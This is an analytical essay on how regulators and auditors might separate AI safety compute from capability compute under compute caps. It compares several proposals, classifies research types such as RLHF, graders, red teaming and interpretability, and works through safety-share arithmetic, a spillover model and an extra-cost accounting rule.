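- Restricting the work it labels as capability work should substantially slow AI progress.
- This should remain true if companies change or redescribe their work to escape the label.
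- Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to label a given activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

Westover and Sheffield point out that counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three. They prefer a narrower definition because it would let companies spend their remaining compute on safety and give outsiders access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. Their exempt categories include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If auditors found the boundaries too hard to judge, they would consider dropping either exemption.

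They would much rather count harmless work as capability work than let real capability work go uncounted, because companies can exploit a loophole more once they know about it. If auditors wrongly count 3 units of safety research as capability work, the company loses room for 3 units of research, and that loss doesn't grow. If auditors wrongly exempt a kind of capability research, the company can move 3 units into it this month and 30 next month.

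Counting every doubtful project as capability work makes sense for slowing AI down, but it biases a safety budget downward. The resulting safety share is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

Westover and Sheffield also treat work that uses little computing as negligible. This assumption fits the history of safety research poorly, since InstructGPT's training and the recall tests behind alternatives to attention needed very little computing. The assumption is safer under a cap, because a company still needs a lot of computing to build a large model around a good idea. But if an idea took little computing to develop, compute logs would not show most of its effect on capabilities.

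### Sorting five kinds of research

The table applies both proposals to the main kinds of past safety research, though neither was written to judge it. The right-hand column is a judgement based on the three requirements and the preference for overcounting.

| Work | If any positive effect counts | With exemptions for narrow safety and product work |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Capability | Capability or product development |
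| AI feedback | Capability | Capability, except perhaps graders that judge only harm |
| Step-level graders | Capability | Capability |
| Red teaming | Safety, until the results train the product | Mostly safety |
| Interpretability | Depends on the project | Safety for detectors of specific dangers, doubtful for general theory |

RLHF would no longer count as safety compute under either rule. InstructGPT mostly made an existing model easier to use, so auditors could plausibly call it product development instead of capability research, but that wouldn't make it safety research. Training a model only to refuse dangerous requests has a better claim to being safety research, because it adds no ability and may lower test scores. But companies often train for helpfulness and harmlessness in the same run, as Anthropic did with Constitutional AI, so auditors can't tell from the run's logged hours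 how much compute went to each.

AI feedback has the same problem, and companies can easily redescribe it too, because the only way to tell whether a grader judges harm or medical advice is to read its written criteria. Unless auditors also checked those criteria, an exemption for harm graders would violate the requirement that companies can't escape the label by reframing their work. Step-level graders are the easiest to classify, since OpenAI presented its own as a way to improve mathematical reasoning.

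Most red teaming would count as safety work, because attacking a finished model to find its faults doesn't make it more capable. But when a company adds the successful attacks to the training data for a general reward model, as Anthropic did with its early crowdworkers' attacks, that training run counts as both safety and capability work. Better ways to draw out a model's abilities would also count as capability work if the product team adopted them.

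Interpretability work would fall into both categories. Probes that block requests about biological weapons belong with safeguards, while probes used to reward a model for making fewer factual mistakes improve the product. Anthropic's induction-head research is harder to place, because it looked like pure safety research until designers outside the company used it. The rule classifies work by its effects, but a company that reports every two weeks has to label such work before anyone knows them, so auditors would have to rely on forecasts.

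### The sample company's safety share

The sample disclosure supports several different safety shares:

| What counts as safety | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capability research | 4 / (4 + 64) | 6% |
| The same, with safeguards added to both sides | (4 + 4) / (4 + 4 + 64) | 11% |
| Non-capability research, plus a tenth of capability research relabelled as alignment | (4 + 6.4) / (4 + 64) | 15% |
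| All of these | (4 + 4 + 6.4) / (4 + 4 + 64) | 20% |

The relabelled tenth raises the safety share from 6% to 15% without any change in how the compute is used. That tenth could consist entirely of RLHF and grader research that the staff sincerely consider alignment work. A stricter auditor could instead find that half of the 4% helped capabilities, which would lower the share to 2 out of 68, or 3%. Anthropic's 6% estimate for July matches the first row, but the company may have separated safety from capability compute differently.

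Even the first row may overcount safety compute, because research that doesn't advance capabilities isn't necessarily about safety. For example, the 4% might include a study of how customers use a chatbot.

Dean and Larsen also show how the sample company might divide its compute after slowing down. Capability research falls to 19% of compute and other research rises to 11%, while safeguards rise to 11% and serving customers to 51%. The safety share of research rises to 11 out of 30, or 37%, which is six times its earlier level, but safety researchers have less than three times as much compute as before. The rest of the increase in share comes from the cut in capability research.

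### Relabelling and the cost of a strict rule

Labelling capability research as safety slightly helps the reputation of a company that publishes its safety share, but under a cap on capability compute it gives the company more computing power. If the sample company had a 15% cap and the auditors missed 6.4 points of capability research, it would be using 21.4%, or 43% more than the cap allowed.

If the safety budget has chips to spare, the leader of a project that serves both safety and capabilities, such as making graders harder to fool, will probably describe it as safety research. Dean and Larsen worry most about capability work that companies misclassify or do with outside computing, and warn that both can happen without explicit deception. They want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company isn't doing either. They also acknowledge that executives might lie, or that staff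 might conspire without their leaders' knowledge.

A strict rule leaves less room for this, but it makes mixed safety work compete with ordinary capability research for the same capped compute. RLHF would still get compute because it improves products. The work most at risk improves capabilities enough to count toward the cap, but not enough to be chosen over other capability research. Research on errors that graders, benchmarks and customers all miss could easily be in this position.

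Supporters of the strict rule can answer that, in the sample, work with little effect on capabilities would get nearly three times as much computing as it does now. This is a good answer for detectors and many kinds of red teaming, but it is less convincing for scalable oversight, because a system that judges difficult work better can nearly always be used to train models better too.

### Requiring publication instead

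Under an earlier proposal, auditors would not have to tell safety work from capability work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that companies could, for example, spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside users and at least 25% on "transparent" safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and outputs from the 25%, with limited exceptions. A company would have little reason to use this compute for capability research if its rivals got the results free, and outsiders could spot flagrant abuse.

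Requiring publication removes much of a company's private gain from relabelling capability work as safety work, but it doesn't stop spillovers to the rest of the field. RLHF and the induction-head research both reached other developers through publication. A rule that made companies publish the output of a quarter of their compute could spread more such ideas, even while making them less profitable for the company that had them. The rule also suits some safety work badly. A company shouldn't publish a working attack on its safeguards against biological weapons, so the exceptions would have to cover a good deal of red teaming.

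Another option is to limit which models may do research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), the LessWrong users elifland and romeo discuss requiring companies to use models several months old for AI research. They consider compute caps about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A lag rule still needs a definition of AI research. If safety researchers may use the newest model and capability researchers may not, auditors must still classify each project as safety or capability research.

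### What spillovers do in Gan's model

The case for accepting some spillover depends on how much the same compute improves safety. Gan's economic model compares the two using assumed numbers. It follows one company from when AI can automate coding to when AI outperforms top experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company starts with 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers.

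If x is the share for capability research, s is the share for safety research and K is the company's total compute, then

speed of capability progress is proportional to √(x × K)

speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

where 1 is the normal speed of safety learning. K doubles every six months, and more capable models also speed up research. Halving the research share cuts the speed of progress to 71% at any given level of capability and total compute. It delays the end of the 18 months by only 4.1 months, because the company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

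A company does half of its safety learning by studying the models it already runs, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half comes from dedicated compute and has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth.

Danger comes from each month that a capable model is in use and from each advance in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion:

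danger = (danger per month + danger per advance × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here S is accumulated safety knowledge. Slowing down adds months of exposure, but it also lets S grow before the more dangerous models arrive.

In the main case, a regulator lets customers lose up to 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months. If the compute for extra safety research comes from customers at a constant rate, their share falls from 45% to about 35%, and safety's share rises from 5% to nearly 15%. Taking the last unit from capability research instead would remove 25% more danger, but customers would wait longer for better models. Gan finds that capability research becomes the better source once it uses more than 64% of compute, even if customers could use every chip that the research later frees. In one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to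 uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that the compute should come from capability research.

These results assume that safety research has no effect on capability. In Gan's model, spillovers from safety research to capability increase the downside of committing early to a constant safety share, because they change how much each rule burdens customers and therefore which rules the regulator can adopt.

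Gan's formulas can also give a rough estimate of the danger from spillovers. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every unit of safety compute advanced capability as much as a unit of capability research. Raising safety's share from 5% to 14.8% would then speed up progress by about 8.5% and end the 18 months roughly a month early, but safety learning would still run 36% faster. By the end, safety knowledge would have cut the danger to about 14% of its level without that knowledge, compared with 12% if there were no spillover and 21% if safety's share had stayed at 5%.

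On these numbers, mixed work is well worth doing, and a rule that eliminated it would do harm. But the formulas assume that capability gains depend on how much compute the work uses. If a small safety project produced a technique that advanced capabilities as much as RLHF did, it would speed up progress by more than its share of compute, and the calculation would miss this. The assumed rate of safety learning is just as uncertain.

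### Counting only the extra cost

Statisticians who measure spending on environmental protection face a similar problem. A filter on a factory chimney only reduces pollution, so they can count its full cost. A cleaner furnace also makes steel, so for equipment like this they may count only the extra cost compared with a dirtier furnace that does the same job. If the cleaner furnace costs $12 million and the dirtier one $10 million, they count $2 million as environmental spending.

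The same rule for AI would be

safety spending = cost of the project − cost of the cheapest version that would serve customers equally well

Suppose a company uses 10 units of compute to train a grader for medical answers, and another 3 to find and fix subtle exploits that customers would never notice. If any benefit to capability makes the work count as capability, the safety figure is zero. If the team's stated purpose decides, the figure could be 13. The extra-cost rule gives 3, which is much closer to what the company gave up for safety.

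The rule works well for safeguards and monitoring, which resemble the chimney filter. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the work it covers, and that figure already measures only the extra cost. What counts under the rule also changes when a safety method becomes ordinary business practice. A chatbot developer with no interest in safety would now pay for some form of preference training, so only the extra work needed to make the model safer would count.

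Counting a safer method's extra computing as safety compute works less well when the method also makes a better product. InstructGPT's full training took about 12 times as much computing as the imitation-only version, but contractors also preferred the result, so some of the extra computing went toward quality. OpenAI's step-by-step labels present the same difficulty, since they cost far more than checking final answers but also helped pick out more correct solutions.

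AI labels are much cheaper than human ones, so a company that switched to AI feedback for safety reasons would save money and, if safety spending is measured as extra cost, report none. That figure accurately measures what the company gave up for safety, but it doesn't mean the company did no safety work, since the switch can also make the model's principles public.

Exploratory research, such as a study of induction heads, is the hardest to fit under these rules because it has no ordinary, less safe version whose cost can be subtracted. An accountant would have to count the whole cost as safety spending, as with the chimney filter, and ignore any later help to capability research.

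A steelmaker can also look up the price of an ordinary furnace, but an AI company would have to say what it would have done if it didn't care about safety. It could raise its reported safety spending by describing a very careless alternative. Auditors could check the claim against the methods that developers such as DeepSeek publish, although those developers train different models for different customers. For monitoring and safeguards, the company could run a sample of the work in an isolated test with the protection switched off and measure the difference.
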